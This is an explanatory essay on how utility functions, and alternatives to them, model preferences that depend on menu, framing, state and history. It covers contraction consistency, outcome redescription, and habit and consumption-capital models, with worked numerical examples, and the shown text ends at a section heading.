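# Utility functions and their alternatives as models of context-dependent and adapting preferences

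## What a utility function represents, and what can make preferences shift

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a real number to each option an agent might have, so that the agent picks the option with the highest number. The standard model of a rational agent has one fixed utility function, which doesn't depend on what other options are available, how the options are worded, or what the agent had yesterday. People's preferences often do depend on such things. A diner may switch from one dessert to another because the waiter mentions a third, and someone who loves a song in its first week may barely notice it by the sixth. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have proposed several ways of representing such agents. Some keep the single function and add to its inputs, while others use several functions, or replace functions with rules and thresholds. Judging between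 these proposals requires knowing exactly what the standard model assumes, which is in some respects much less than its name suggests.

### Preferences, menus and choices

The model starts from a preference relation, which specifies, for every pair of options x and y, whether the agent considers x at least as good as y. The agent is indifferent between x and y if it considers each at least as good as the other. It strictly prefers x if it considers x at least as good as y but not the reverse. The relation must be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for every pair, the agent considers x at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both, so no two options are incomparable. Transitivity means that if the agent considers x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then it considers x at least as good as z.

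People's preferences can violate both completeness and transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda, so her preferences are incomplete. It also describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who likes coffee unsweetened is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet prefers the first cup to the last. Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, describes a questionnaire in which students compared nine travel packages two at a time. Of the 458 who answered, only 57 (12%) had no intransitivities. The median number of inconsistent triples was 7 out of a possible 84, so most students violated transitivity, but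 usually in a small share of the triples.

A menu is the set of options from which the agent chooses, and a choice function is a rule that specifies what the agent picks from each menu. The rule covers menus the agent will never face, so nobody ever observes a complete choice function. A preference relation produces a choice function when the agent picks the best option from every menu. In Rubinstein's account, the rational agent asks what is desirable, then what is feasible, and then chooses the most desirable of the feasible options. The order matters because the agent settles its desires before looking at the menu.

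### When one number per option is enough

If there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function. The worst option gets the number 1, the worst of the rest gets 2, and so on, with tied options sharing a number. Completeness and transitivity are also enough for an infinite list of options. Each option in turn gets the same number as any earlier option it ties with, or otherwise a number between those of the earlier options just below and just above it. Such a number always exists because there is another real number between any two.

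Quantities that vary continuously do not fit on a list, and here the construction can fail. Suppose a buyer ranks flats by quietness and looks at the light only to break exact ties. Preferences of this kind are lexicographic, because they work like the order of words in a dictionary. Let both quantities run continuously from 0 to 1, and suppose that some utility function u represented her ranking. The proof that it cannot is short:

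1. Fix a level of quietness a. She prefers the bright flat (a, 1) to the dark flat (a, 0), so u(a, 1) is greater than u(a, 0), and between the two numbers there is an interval with some width.
2. Take any higher level of quietness b. She prefers even the dark flat (b, 0) to the bright flat (a, 1), so the whole interval for b lies above the whole interval for a.
3. Every level of quietness therefore has an interval of its own, and no two of them overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, and different intervals contain different fractions.
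4. But one can put all the fractions in a list, and one cannot do that with all the real numbers from 0 to 1. There are not enough fractions to go round, so u does not exist.

The problem arises only because quietness and light vary continuously. If the buyer scored each in whole points from 1 to 10, ten times the quietness score plus the light score would reproduce her ranking exactly. Her ranking stays the same whatever the menu, but with continuous scores it makes more distinctions than real numbers can represent.

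Her preferences are not continuous. Continuity means that if x is better than y, then everything close enough to x is also better than everything close enough to y. She prefers a perfectly quiet bright flat to a perfectly quiet dark one, but she would prefer the dark one if the bright one were even slightly less quiet. Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that if complete and transitive preferences are also continuous, a utility function represents them. In Rubinstein's version, the options are bundles of goods, any bundle on the straight line between two options is also an option, and the utility function is itself continuous. A utility function can exist without continuity, though. Someone who cares only about whole euros and ignores the cents has discontinuous preferences, but a utility function that rounds amounts down to the nearest euro represents them.

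People do forget this condition. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) complained that finance textbooks were muddled about it. He said Fama and Miller, for example, claimed that comparability and transitivity were enough for a utility function to exist, and he pointed out that one can fail to exist even with a single good.

### What the numbers mean

A utility function of this kind represents only the order of an agent's preferences. If u represents those preferences, so does u cubed, or any other transformation of u that keeps larger numbers larger. If u assigns 10 to tea and 5 to coffee, the agent prefers tea, but that doesn't mean tea is twice as good.

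Earlier economists largely assumed that people seek pleasure, and they used "utility" to mean the amount of it. On that view, a person preferred x to y because x gave more pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued in the 1900s that nobody could measure such a quantity accurately and that social scientists should use only rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference through choice alone, without reference to mental states, though most economists did not follow him. Philosophers still disagree about whether preferences are states of mind or patterns in behaviour. On either view, x now gets the higher number because the agent prefers it. The theorist assigns these numbers, and they need not correspond to pleasure or to any other quantity in the agent's head.

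In choices under risk, the options are lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility if its preferences over them are complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The version of continuity used here requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

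The theorem also shows how to find the numbers. Suppose someone prefers a week in the mountains to a week by the sea, and the sea to staying at home. We set home at 0 and the mountains at 1, then offer her a choice between the sea for certain and a gamble between the mountains and home. If she is indifferent when the mountains have a probability of 0.7, the sea gets 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once we choose them the other values are fixed and we can compare differences. Here, the step from home to the sea is larger than the step from the sea to the mountains. The numbers represent which gambles she would take, and the theorem gives no reason to think they also measure how much she would enjoy each holiday.

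### Contraction consistency

A condition on choice functions called contraction consistency links the ranking to behaviour. It requires that an agent who chooses an option from a menu also choose it from every smaller menu that contains it. Amartya Sen calls this condition property alpha, and some authors call it independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anyone who maximises a fixed utility function satisfies it, because an option with the highest utility on a menu still has the highest utility when other options are removed.

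*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a man who chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies when he learns that crème caramel is also available. His first choice requires u(pie) > u(brownies) and his second requires u(brownies) > u(pie), so no assignment of numbers to the three desserts can represent both.

The implication also runs the other way. Rubinstein proves that if an agent picks exactly one option from each menu, the menus include all pairs and triples, and the choices are contraction consistent, then some preference relation produces them. The heart of the proof is a cycle. Suppose that in pairs the agent takes x over y, y over z, and z over x. Now offer all three. Whichever the agent picks, there is a pair in which that same option loses, and so contraction consistency fails. A contraction-consistent agent therefore has no cycles,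 and the pairwise choices give a ranking. A similar argument shows that the pick from any larger menu must win all its pairs. With finitely many options, then, contraction consistency and having a utility function come to the same thing. (If the agent may declare several options equally acceptable, one needs a companion condition about ties.)

Cycles and menu effects are separate failures, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose the man also chooses brownies over crème caramel and pie over crème caramel. His pairwise choices are then transitive, so a questionnaire that asked only about pairs would not reveal the inconsistency, which appears only when he chooses from all three. Whether a utility function describes agents like him is a different question from whether they lose by their choices, as in the well-known argument that a trader could pump money out of someone with cyclic preferences.

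It is also not obvious that he has done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite guest, Erna, who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were an orange beside it. Her choices follow the same pattern as the pie and the brownies, and they are ordinary good manners. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded more generally that one cannot tell whether a choice function is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the agent's aims, values or norms. This seems right about rationality, but contraction consistency still tests whether one fixed function over apples, oranges and empty plates describes Erna, and she fails that test. The most popular way to rescue the single function is to describe her outcomes more fully, so that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking an apple.

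### Menu, frame, state and history

"Context" covers several things that can change a choice, and a theory that handles one of them may be useless for another. We can write the choice as C(A, f, s, h), where A is the menu, f is how the menu is presented, s is the agent's present state and h is the agent's past. The standard model drops f, s and h and requires the remaining function, C(A), to be contraction consistent.

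In the dessert case, the agent's preference depends on the menu. Pie and brownies are both available throughout, but the agent switches between them because of another item on the menu.

Framing changes how a menu is presented but not the options on it. The standard model excludes framing effects even without its axioms, because it defines a menu as a set, and a set has no order, repeated entries or default. Two of Rubinstein's nine travel packages described the same weekend in Paris, with the hotel, the food rating and the price of $574 listed in a different order. All the students said they were indifferent between the two, yet when they compared each version with a weekend in Rome at $612, a quarter of them gave answers that violated transitivity. Some of these violations may be wavering over a close choice, since no student answered the same question twice, but a model that treats the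 two descriptions as one option has no way to represent different answers to them.

An agent's state is its condition at the moment of choice, such as hunger, tiredness or pain. Feeding behaviour varies with blood sugar, and sexual behaviour with hormone levels. A change in state can change preferences even when the menu and its wording stay the same, so a person may want soup at noon but not at two.

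History is what the agent has consumed or lived through. For example, someone may tire of a favourite mustard and come to prefer another brand. History is not sharply distinct from state, because the past can affect a choice only through what it has left in the agent, such as a memory, a tolerance or a changed palate. If the description of the state were complete, history would be redundant. In practice, researchers know more about an agent's past purchases than about the agent's nervous system, so they keep history as a separate variable or summarise it as a single running stock of past consumption.

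A reference point, the level from which the agent judges outcomes as gains or losses, can belong under any of these headings, depending on whether it comes from the other options, from the label "default" or from what the agent is used to. Learning can also look like a change of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visitor who happily stays for tea but goes home at once when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor learned something about the host from the longer menu, and his ranking of evenings may not have changed.

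These distinctions matter when interpreting evidence. An experimenter who adds a third dessert and also lists the desserts in a new order has changed both the menu and the frame. If the subjects have just eaten lunch, their state has changed too.

### Four ways for value to decline

The observation that people care less about a good once they have had plenty of it has a similar problem, because at least four different things fit that description.

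Diminishing marginal utility is the fact that the third scoop of ice cream today is worth less than the first. Suppose a woman would pay €3 for one scoop, €2 more for a second and €1 more for a third. A fixed utility function over bundles of scoops and money describes her completely: add 3, 5 or 6 to the money she has left, depending on whether she gets one, two or three scoops. In this model nothing about her changes as she eats. The function covers all the possible bundles at once, and its slope gets flatter. (The decline does need a yardstick, here money. "More scoops are better" is all that her ranking of scoops alone contains, and the numbers 1, 4, 9 fit that as well as 3, 5, 6.)

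Satiation is a temporary fall in the value of more of a good after recent consumption. An hour after three scoops she might pay 50 cents for another, and tomorrow €3 again. The fixed function values the first scoop of any bundle at €3 at any time, so it needs an input for when she last ate. How much of the decline counts as satiation depends partly on how long the modeller makes each period. If a period is a day, three scoops in an afternoon are a single bundle with diminishing marginal utility, but if it is ten minutes, the same scoops are a case of satiation.

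In habit formation, past consumption raises the standard against which the agent experiences present consumption. After a year of excellent ice cream every evening, one scoop feels merely normal and an evening without it feels like a deprivation. This differs observably from satiation, which makes her want the next scoop less. Habit makes her enjoy a given amount less but can make her want the next scoop more, much as a heavy coffee drinker craves coffee in the morning. In that case, the good has "lost value" only in the sense that she enjoys a given amount less.

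Finally, long-run hedonic adaptation is the fading, over months or years, of the feelings that follow a lasting change in circumstances, such as a bigger flat, a higher salary or an injury. It concerns how people feel, while a utility function in the modern sense represents what they choose. People's feelings can fade while their choices stay the same. For example, a man who stopped noticing the view from his window long ago may still refuse to swap his flat for one that faces a wall. A fall in his reported pleasure is therefore not evidence that his preferences have changed, though it would have been on the old reading of utility as pleasure.

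Diminishing marginal utility is the only one of the four that a fixed utility function over single-period bundles can represent without another variable. Modeling satiation requires the time since the last helping, and modeling habit requires a record of past consumption. Modeling adaptation requires the time since the change and an account of how feeling affects choice.

Menu effects and fading value are separate problems for the standard model. The man's choice about brownies doesn't depend on his past, and the woman's ice cream can lose value for her even if she faces the same menu every day. An alternative may explain one problem but not the other, so it is worth asking whether each one explains both why the choice between the same two options changes with the menu and why familiar goods lose value.

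## One utility function over more fully described outcomes

When someone's choices violate contraction consistency, the person may be consistent and the observer's description of the outcomes incomplete. "Steak" and "a large slice of cake" are labels for outcomes that also differ in quality, company and manners. Someone who cares about those things can look inconsistent to an observer who records only the labels. In some well-known cases, adding the missing details explains the choices very well.

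### The diner and the cake

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a restaurant customer in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. As Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler retell it in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), the customer orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. This is the same pattern as the pie and the brownies, so no fixed pair of numbers for chicken and steak can represent his choices.

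Sen attributes the switch to the "epistemic value of the menu", meaning that the customer learns from it. A restaurant that serves frog's legs probably has a cook who can handle a steak. Suppose the customer values a good steak at 10, chicken at 6 wherever he eats it, and a bad steak at 2. If p is the probability that the kitchen is good, the expected utility of steak is 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, so he should order steak when p is above 0.5. Suppose also that 30% of the restaurants in town have good kitchens, and that 60% of the good ones serve frog's legs but only 5% of the bad ones do. If the menu has no frog's legs, p falls to about 0.15 and the expected utility of steak is 3.2, so he orders chicken. If it has them, p rises to about 0.84 and the expected utility of steak is 8.7, so he orders steak. His beliefs about the kitchen differ between the two cases, but his utilities are the same.

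One strength of this account is that it makes testable predictions. If a friend had already told the diner that the cook was excellent, he should order steak from the short menu. He should also order steak if the waiter brings the long menu and apologises that the frog's legs have run out, because he can still infer from the menu that the cook is good.

Sen's own example is a guest at a college tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Let the slices have sizes 1, 2 and 3. From the two smaller slices he takes size 1, but from all three he takes size 2, so again no fixed utilities for the slices can explain both choices. He likes cake but doesn't want to look greedy, and whether a slice looks greedy depends on the slices next to it, even though he learns nothing from seeing them. We can describe each outcome by the slice's size and whether it is the largest on the plate,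 and set its utility to its size, minus 1.5 if it is the largest. From the two smaller slices, the scores are 1 and 0.5, and he takes size 1. From all three they are 1, 2 and 1.5, and he takes size 2.

The new function and his habit can lead to different predictions. If the plate held one slice of size 1 and one of size 4, the scores would be 1 and 2.5, so he would take the bigger slice, while an observer who knew only his habit would predict the smaller. The modeller can make the penalty so large that he never takes the largest slice, but that amounts to claiming that no amount of cake could persuade him to take it.

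Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that the modeller should correct a description of the options that omits someone's motives, values or conventions. They add that this holds whether or not the choices violate contraction consistency. So a modeller who knows that the guest worries about greed should include greed even if his choices look consistent. By the same logic, the modeller shouldn't invent a motive just because the choices seem odd. Kalai and colleagues' own method, which counts the orderings needed to explain a set of choices, is for cases where nobody knows the motives.

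### Outcomes that include what might have happened

Choices under risk that seem to violate the standard theory can also fit it once outcomes are described more fully. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, let the utility of a decision depend on what would have happened under the alternatives. A doctor who puts "do no harm" first may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to lose a patient whom the drug would have saved. The patient dies in both cases, so a utility function over survival alone can't represent this preference. Koch and colleagues prove that an agent who maximises expected utility over the fuller outcomes satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, although the same agent can violate them if outcomes include only what actually happened.

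They apply this to the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that conflicts with expected utility. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most people also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). The second implies that 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

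Including regret in the outcomes can remove the contradiction. Suppose the utility of an outcome is the money won plus 1 − e^(−λr), where r is the amount by which the chosen lottery pays more than the rejected one and λ is a positive constant. The added term is a pleasure that never exceeds 1 when r is positive, and a regret that grows exponentially with the shortfall when r is negative. With λ at 0.003 and independent lotteries, the certain $3,000 has an expected utility of about 2,985. The 80% gamble has only about 1,580, because one time in five the gambler wins nothing after giving up a certain $3,000. Between the two long shots, the chance of $4,000 is preferred, with about −820 against −23,664 for the chance of $3,000. The gap is so large because the greatest possible regret comes from winning nothing when the other lottery paid $4,000, and only someone who chose the $3,000 lottery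 can feel it.

So a single function fits both choices, but it implies oddly strong regret. At this value of λ, the regret at missing $4,000 weighs as much as $160,000 in winnings. Smaller values of λ also fit, but they all give a figure above $10,000. Experimenters could test the formula by offering the same people other gambles, and it would be surprising if it fit those choices too.

### A utility function for anything

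If outcomes can include anything at all, it is hard to find an agent without a utility function. This point came up in a long argument on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, after Kaj Sotala posted *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* in 2010. Sotala accepted that one could in principle write down an enormously complicated utility function for a human, and he thought utility functions were a good tool for designing AI, but he doubted that they were the most useful model of people. As an alternative he described decision field theory, published by the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend in 1993. In this theory, a person's attention moves back and forth between the possible payoffs, and support for each action builds up until one action has enough to reach a threshold. Important decisions have a higher threshold and so take longer. Sotala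 noted that even this theory keeps the payoffs fixed over time, which he thought was plainly false of people.

A commenter called timtyler answered that a utility function can represent any computable agent, meaning any agent whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. His construction goes like this:

1. Take a model of the agent, of whatever kind, and give it the agent's sensory inputs.
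2. List everything the agent could do at that moment. Assign utility 1 to the action that the model produces and 0 to every other action.
3. Perform the action with the highest utility.

The wrapped model does exactly what the original did and maximises utility at every step. In timtyler's view, this also showed that the function need not be enormously complicated, since the wrapper is only slightly longer than the model inside it.

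Other commenters criticised the method. One objected that utilities belong to outcomes, not actions, since an action rarely settles what will happen. timtyler replied that an agent can control only its actions and that physics determines the rest. Another pointed out that the method also makes atoms utility maximisers, with a utility function that favours Brownian motion. timtyler accepted such comparisons and cited the principle of least action in physics.

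The most serious complaint was that one must already know what the agent will do before assigning the utilities, so the construction predicts nothing. This is slightly unfair, because if the model inside predicts the agent's next action, the wrapped version does too. But as Sotala said in reply, the prediction comes entirely from the model inside. The ones and zeros add no information, and they don't rank the actions the agent didn't choose. If the chosen action becomes impossible, every remaining action has utility 0, and one has to run the inner model again to find out what the agent would do instead. An ordinary utility function already ranks the remaining actions.

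timtyler thought utility-based models were most useful for applying general theorems and for comparing different kinds of agent, such as a person and a machine. It's hard to see how the wrapper helps with the comparison. Any two wrapped agents have the same list of utilities, a single 1 and a great many 0s, and every difference between them is inside the models.

A commenter in the same thread gave a better defence of utility functions, arguing that economists do well with a very simple one and the assumption that people pursue it reasonably competently. They can predict, for example, that people will buy less of something when its price rises and that rent ceilings cause housing shortages. Others thought some of these predictions were trivial and others political, but the general point seems right. A simple function is useful because it leaves most things out, so there are many choices it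 couldn't fit, whereas the wrapper fits all of them.

Another version of the same move makes the menu part of the outcome, so that "brownies" becomes "brownies from a menu of pie, brownies and crème caramel". The man who switched from pie to brownies when he heard about the crème caramel is then no longer inconsistent, because his two choices had no outcome in common. In general, the outcome of picking x from menu A is the pair (x, A), and u(x, A) is 1 if the agent picks x from A and 0 otherwise. Every choice function maximises a utility function of this kind, including those of people with cyclic preferences. Contraction consistency can't be violated, because it compares choices of the same option from different menus, and no option now appears on more than one menu.

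The mathematics allows outcomes to include the menu they were chosen from, but this departs from the standard use of a utility function, which is to describe what an agent wants without mentioning any particular menu. It also gives up most of the predictions. Ten desserts make 45 pairs and 968 larger menus. If a diner has one fixed ranking, her choices from the pairs determine what she will pick from every larger menu, but if her utilities can depend on the menu in any way, they don't determine any of those picks.

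### Which differences count

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription. On his view, one may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The tea-party guest's outcomes meet this condition because it is reasonable to care about looking greedy. Taking the largest slice on the plate is therefore a different outcome from taking a slice of the same size when there is a bigger one beside it. Pie ordered from a menu in blue ink is the same outcome as pie ordered from a menu in black ink, unless someone can give a good reason to prefer one to the other.

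The axioms would rule nothing out if each agent's own preferences decided which outcomes are different, though this might seem the more tolerant approach. Anyone with cyclic preferences could deny being inconsistent by insisting that, for him, pie instead of brownies is a different thing from pie instead of crème caramel. Some restriction on which outcomes count as different therefore has to come from something other than the agent's preferences.

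The objection to Broome's restriction is that somebody has to judge what it is reasonable to care about before anyone can check whether the axioms hold. Many economists, and philosophers who follow David Hume, think that no preference is irrational by itself, only inconsistent with others. The axioms appeal to them partly because applying them doesn't require judging what people want. The need for such a judgement is a real drawback, but Sen thought much the same drawback was unavoidable when he concluded that consistency depends on something external to choice.

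An example that Koch and colleagues take from the statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil shows how much depends on such judgements. A player of Russian roulette must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. His utility function gives him one point if he survives with the more dangerous gun when the safer one would have killed him, half a point if he survives with the safer gun when the more dangerous one would have killed him, and otherwise nothing. If the two guns are independent, the more dangerous one earns him an average of 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42 of a point, and the safer one earns half of 6/7 × 1/6, or 3/42. He therefore picks the gun more likely to kill him, which Gelman and Mikhaeil reasonably considered nonsense.

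Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a bail decision. A judge can release people after their arrest or demand cash bail, and the police will rearrest 1/6 of those she releases and 1/7 of those on bail. If the two results are independent for each person, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge who minds the harm that the state causes more than the harm that it fails to prevent might well choose release, and the roulette player's utility function represents her preferences exactly. The axioms don't distinguish between the two, even though the judge has a good reason to care about what would have happened otherwise and the roulette player has none.

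For predicting behaviour, though, Broome's rule is probably too strict. A hotel guest who refuses room 13 may have no good reason, but a model that treats rooms 12 and 13 as the same outcome will never predict his refusal. The modeller needs evidence, apart from the refusal itself, that the guest cares about the room number.

Finer outcomes also create preferences that are very hard to observe. A complete ranking has to compare taking a slice of size 2 when a bigger one is available with taking a slice of size 2 when it is the biggest, and no plate offers both options. The host can't solve this by handing the guest one or the other, because nobody looks greedy for eating what the host gave him. Koch and colleagues face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because their decision-maker has to rank every possible policy, including those a doctor could follow only if she knew in advance what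 each drug would do to each patient.

### Building outcomes from reasons

One way to limit redescription is to build all outcomes from a limited set of properties. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) model an agent who pays attention to only some properties of the options, which they call "motivationally salient". An earlier version, *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), calls her ranking of combinations of properties her "fundamental preference relation". In symbols, if P(x, K) is the set of properties that option x has in context K, and M(K) is the set of properties that are salient in K, she picks the option x for which P(x, K) ∩ M(K) ranks highest.

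Context can affect an agent's choice in two ways. It can change which properties are salient, as when a traveller who reads the price first thinks mainly about price. The salient properties can also involve the context, such as being the largest slice on the plate or breaking a local rule of politeness. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a biscuit. People care whether taking it would be polite, which isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit. If the same properties are salient everywhere, the agent can still have one utility function over combinations of properties, as the tea-party guest does. If salience varies, her underlying ranking stays fixed, but she applies it to different features at different times.

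Describing outcomes by their properties has an advantage over writing the whole menu into them, because the same properties recur in new combinations. Suppose we have watched a guest avoid the largest slice of cake and, on another day, leave the last biscuit. Even if he has never faced a plate on which the largest sandwich is also the last one, we can predict that he won't take it. Dietrich and List think standard choice theory has rather neglected such predictions about unobserved contexts.

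The advantage depends on having an independent account of salience. Suppose "being pie" and "being brownies" both count as properties, and the agent likes each of them better than nothing. If we call "being pie" the only salient property whenever he picks pie, and "being brownies" the only salient one whenever he picks brownies, the framework fits anything he does, just as timtyler's wrapper does.

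### What a redescription must predict

Dietrich and List object that fitting a preference relation to past choices isn't the same as predicting choices. A redescription explains a choice only if the modeller can tell when the added feature is present without looking at what the agent picked. It should then be possible to see the choice change when only the feature changes, and stay the same when only the menu does.

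This matters because different motives can produce identical choices. Kalai and colleagues mention the economist Daniel McFadden's observation that restaurant customers tend to order the second-cheapest wine on the list. Formally, such a customer is like the guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, with price in place of size. If he avoids the cheapest wine because he thinks it is undrinkable, he should order it once he has tasted it and liked it. If he doesn't want his companion to think him stingy, tasting it would make no difference, but dining alone would. Knowing what he would order from every possible wine list wouldn't tell us which reason he had, and either reason would be enough to give him a utility function.

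We don't yet have such an explanation for the choice made by the man with the brownies. Saying that he likes pie less when there is crème caramel only restates what he did. If someone suggested that he takes crème caramel as a sign of a good pastry cook, as the diner did with frog's legs, we could test this by telling him about the cook beforehand and seeing whether he still ordered the pie.

The modeller can also easily test the tea-party guest by leaving him alone with the cake. If he still takes the second-largest slice, the wish not to look greedy to others can't be the whole explanation. The modeller may then suggest that he doesn't want to seem greedy even to himself. That could be true, but it needs a new test, perhaps one in which the guest can't see which slice is the largest when he chooses.

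## One utility function with a memory of past consumption

Someone who tires of a song after six weeks can still have a single, fixed utility function if its inputs are whole histories of listening. The fiftieth play of a song can then add less utility than the first. This approach adds the past to the description of an outcome, much as the description of the tea-party guest's cake can include greed. Economists usually represent habit and satiation this way.

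### Ranking whole histories

The model they started from is discounted utility, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. If c₁ is consumption in the first period, c₂ in the second and so on, the value of a history is

v(c₁) + δv(c₂) + δ²v(c₃) + …

Here v is the utility of one period's consumption, and δ, usually a little below 1, is the weight on each period relative to the one before. The same v applies in every period, whatever the person consumed before. Soup on Tuesday adds the same utility whether or not there was soup on Monday, so a person with these preferences never gets used to anything or tired of it.

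One remedy is to rank consumption histories directly, so that the value of Tuesday's soup can depend on what the agent ate on Monday. Another is to keep the sum but give v a second input, a stock that summarises past consumption. Both describe the same kind of preferences, because past consumption determines the stock. Either way, each history gets one number, and the agent's ranking of histories stays fixed while her ranking of soup and salad for tonight changes.

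If she takes soup on Monday and salad from the same menu on Tuesday, she has chosen soup followed by salad over soup followed by soup. But as with other redescriptions, an unrestricted utility function could fit almost any sequence of choices, because nobody lives through the same history twice. A model of this kind therefore rules out choices only through its assumptions about how past consumption builds up the stock and how the stock affects v.

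### Habits

Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, name several early models in which the stock is a habit, including Robert Pollak's 1970 model of consumer demand and Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal's 1973 model of how fast an economy should grow if people get used to what they have. In the simplest version, the habit is a weighted average of past consumption, and the agent's utility depends only on how much her current consumption exceeds some fraction of that habit.

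Suppose felt consumption is c − 0.5h, where h is the habit, and the habit closes half the gap to actual consumption each period. A woman with no habit starts to consume 10 units per period:

| Period | Consumption | Habit | Felt consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.75 | 5.625 |
| 4, if she has to cut back | 5 | 8.75 | 0.625 |

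If she keeps consuming 10 units, her habit approaches 10 and her felt consumption approaches 5. If she is instead cut to 5 units in the fourth period, her felt consumption in that period is 0.625, compared with 2.8125 for someone who had consumed 5 from the beginning. If she stays at 5 units, her felt consumption slowly rises toward 2.5, the same level the other person approaches.

The habit makes her enjoy her consumption less but value an additional unit more. Let the utility of a period be the square root of felt consumption, a concave function whose slope gets flatter as felt consumption rises. Without a habit, 5 units give a utility of 2.24, and a sixth would add 0.21. With a habit of 8.75, the same 5 units give 0.79, and a sixth would add 0.48, because her lower felt consumption puts her on a steeper part of the curve.

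An additional unit also reduces later utility, because it raises the habit. Felt consumption falls by 0.25 in the next period, 0.125 in the one after, and half a unit in total over all later periods. Someone who foresees this will start low and let her consumption rise. Suppose she has 20 units to divide between two periods and gives both periods equal weight. An even split would be best without habits, but with them it gives a total utility of 5.90, while consuming about 7.1 and then 12.9 gives 6.00. Baucells and Sarin report more generally that, in a model that subtracts the whole habit, the best plan is to increase consumption over time if the initial habit is low enough.

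In these models, a "long-run utility function" is a simpler utility function that describes people's choices once their habits have settled. A shopper who faces new prices buys one basket this month and a different one after she has got used to the change, and the long-run function would describe only the later basket. Such a function does not always exist. Pollak, in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, gave a counterexample to a conjecture by the economist von Weizsäcker about when it does, and proved that for one family of linear models it exists only if short-run demand has a particular form. An observer who looked only at the shopper's settled purchases might therefore find that no utility function fits them, even though she was maximising one at every moment.

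### Stable tastes and consumption capital

Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, not by changes in taste. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and "are the same to all men". They thought an economist who appealed to a change in taste had given up looking for an explanation.

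Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that the listener wants music appreciation rather than music itself. He produces appreciation from his time and from a skill that grows with listening. They called this kind of skill "consumption capital". His utility function covers appreciation and other such products, and it doesn't change. Only the cost of producing appreciation changes, and they called this cost a shadow price because appreciation isn't sold on a market.

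For example, suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two. With experience, a unit takes him half an hour instead of an hour, so he will want more of it. Whether he also spends more hours listening depends on how much more he wants. If he goes from 4 units a week to 12, his listening rises from four hours to six. If he goes only from 4 to 6, it falls to three. Stigler and Becker pointed out that time spent on music is more likely to grow with exposure when demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that it responds more than proportionally to the time a unit takes.

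Harmful addictions work in reverse. A heroin user wants euphoria, but past use reduces how much he gets from each dose. Suppose a dose once gave him 4 units of euphoria and now gives 2, so each unit costs twice as much. If he cuts his euphoria from 8 units to 6, he needs three doses instead of two. If he cuts it to 2, he needs only one. Use grows with exposure only if demand for euphoria is inelastic, and Stigler and Becker concluded that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, though people usually think addiction causes the inelastic demand. They also inferred that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would mostly take money from addicts without much reducing their use.

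An article in the Mises Institute's Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker defined changes of taste out of existence. If someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, most people would say her tastes have changed, and calling it a change in consumption capital adds nothing. This is fair as a complaint about words, but a change of taste can happen to anyone at any time, whereas a change in consumption capital has to follow from what the person consumed or learned. If two sisters with the same tastes and education ate the same ice cream all year and only one switched, Stigler and Becker would have to find some other difference between them. They admitted that no direct proof of their thesis was possible and asked economists to judge it by how much it explained.

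Their stronger claim, that tastes hardly differ between people, isn't needed to represent adaptation. It is enough that each person's function stays the same over time.

### Addiction as a consistent plan

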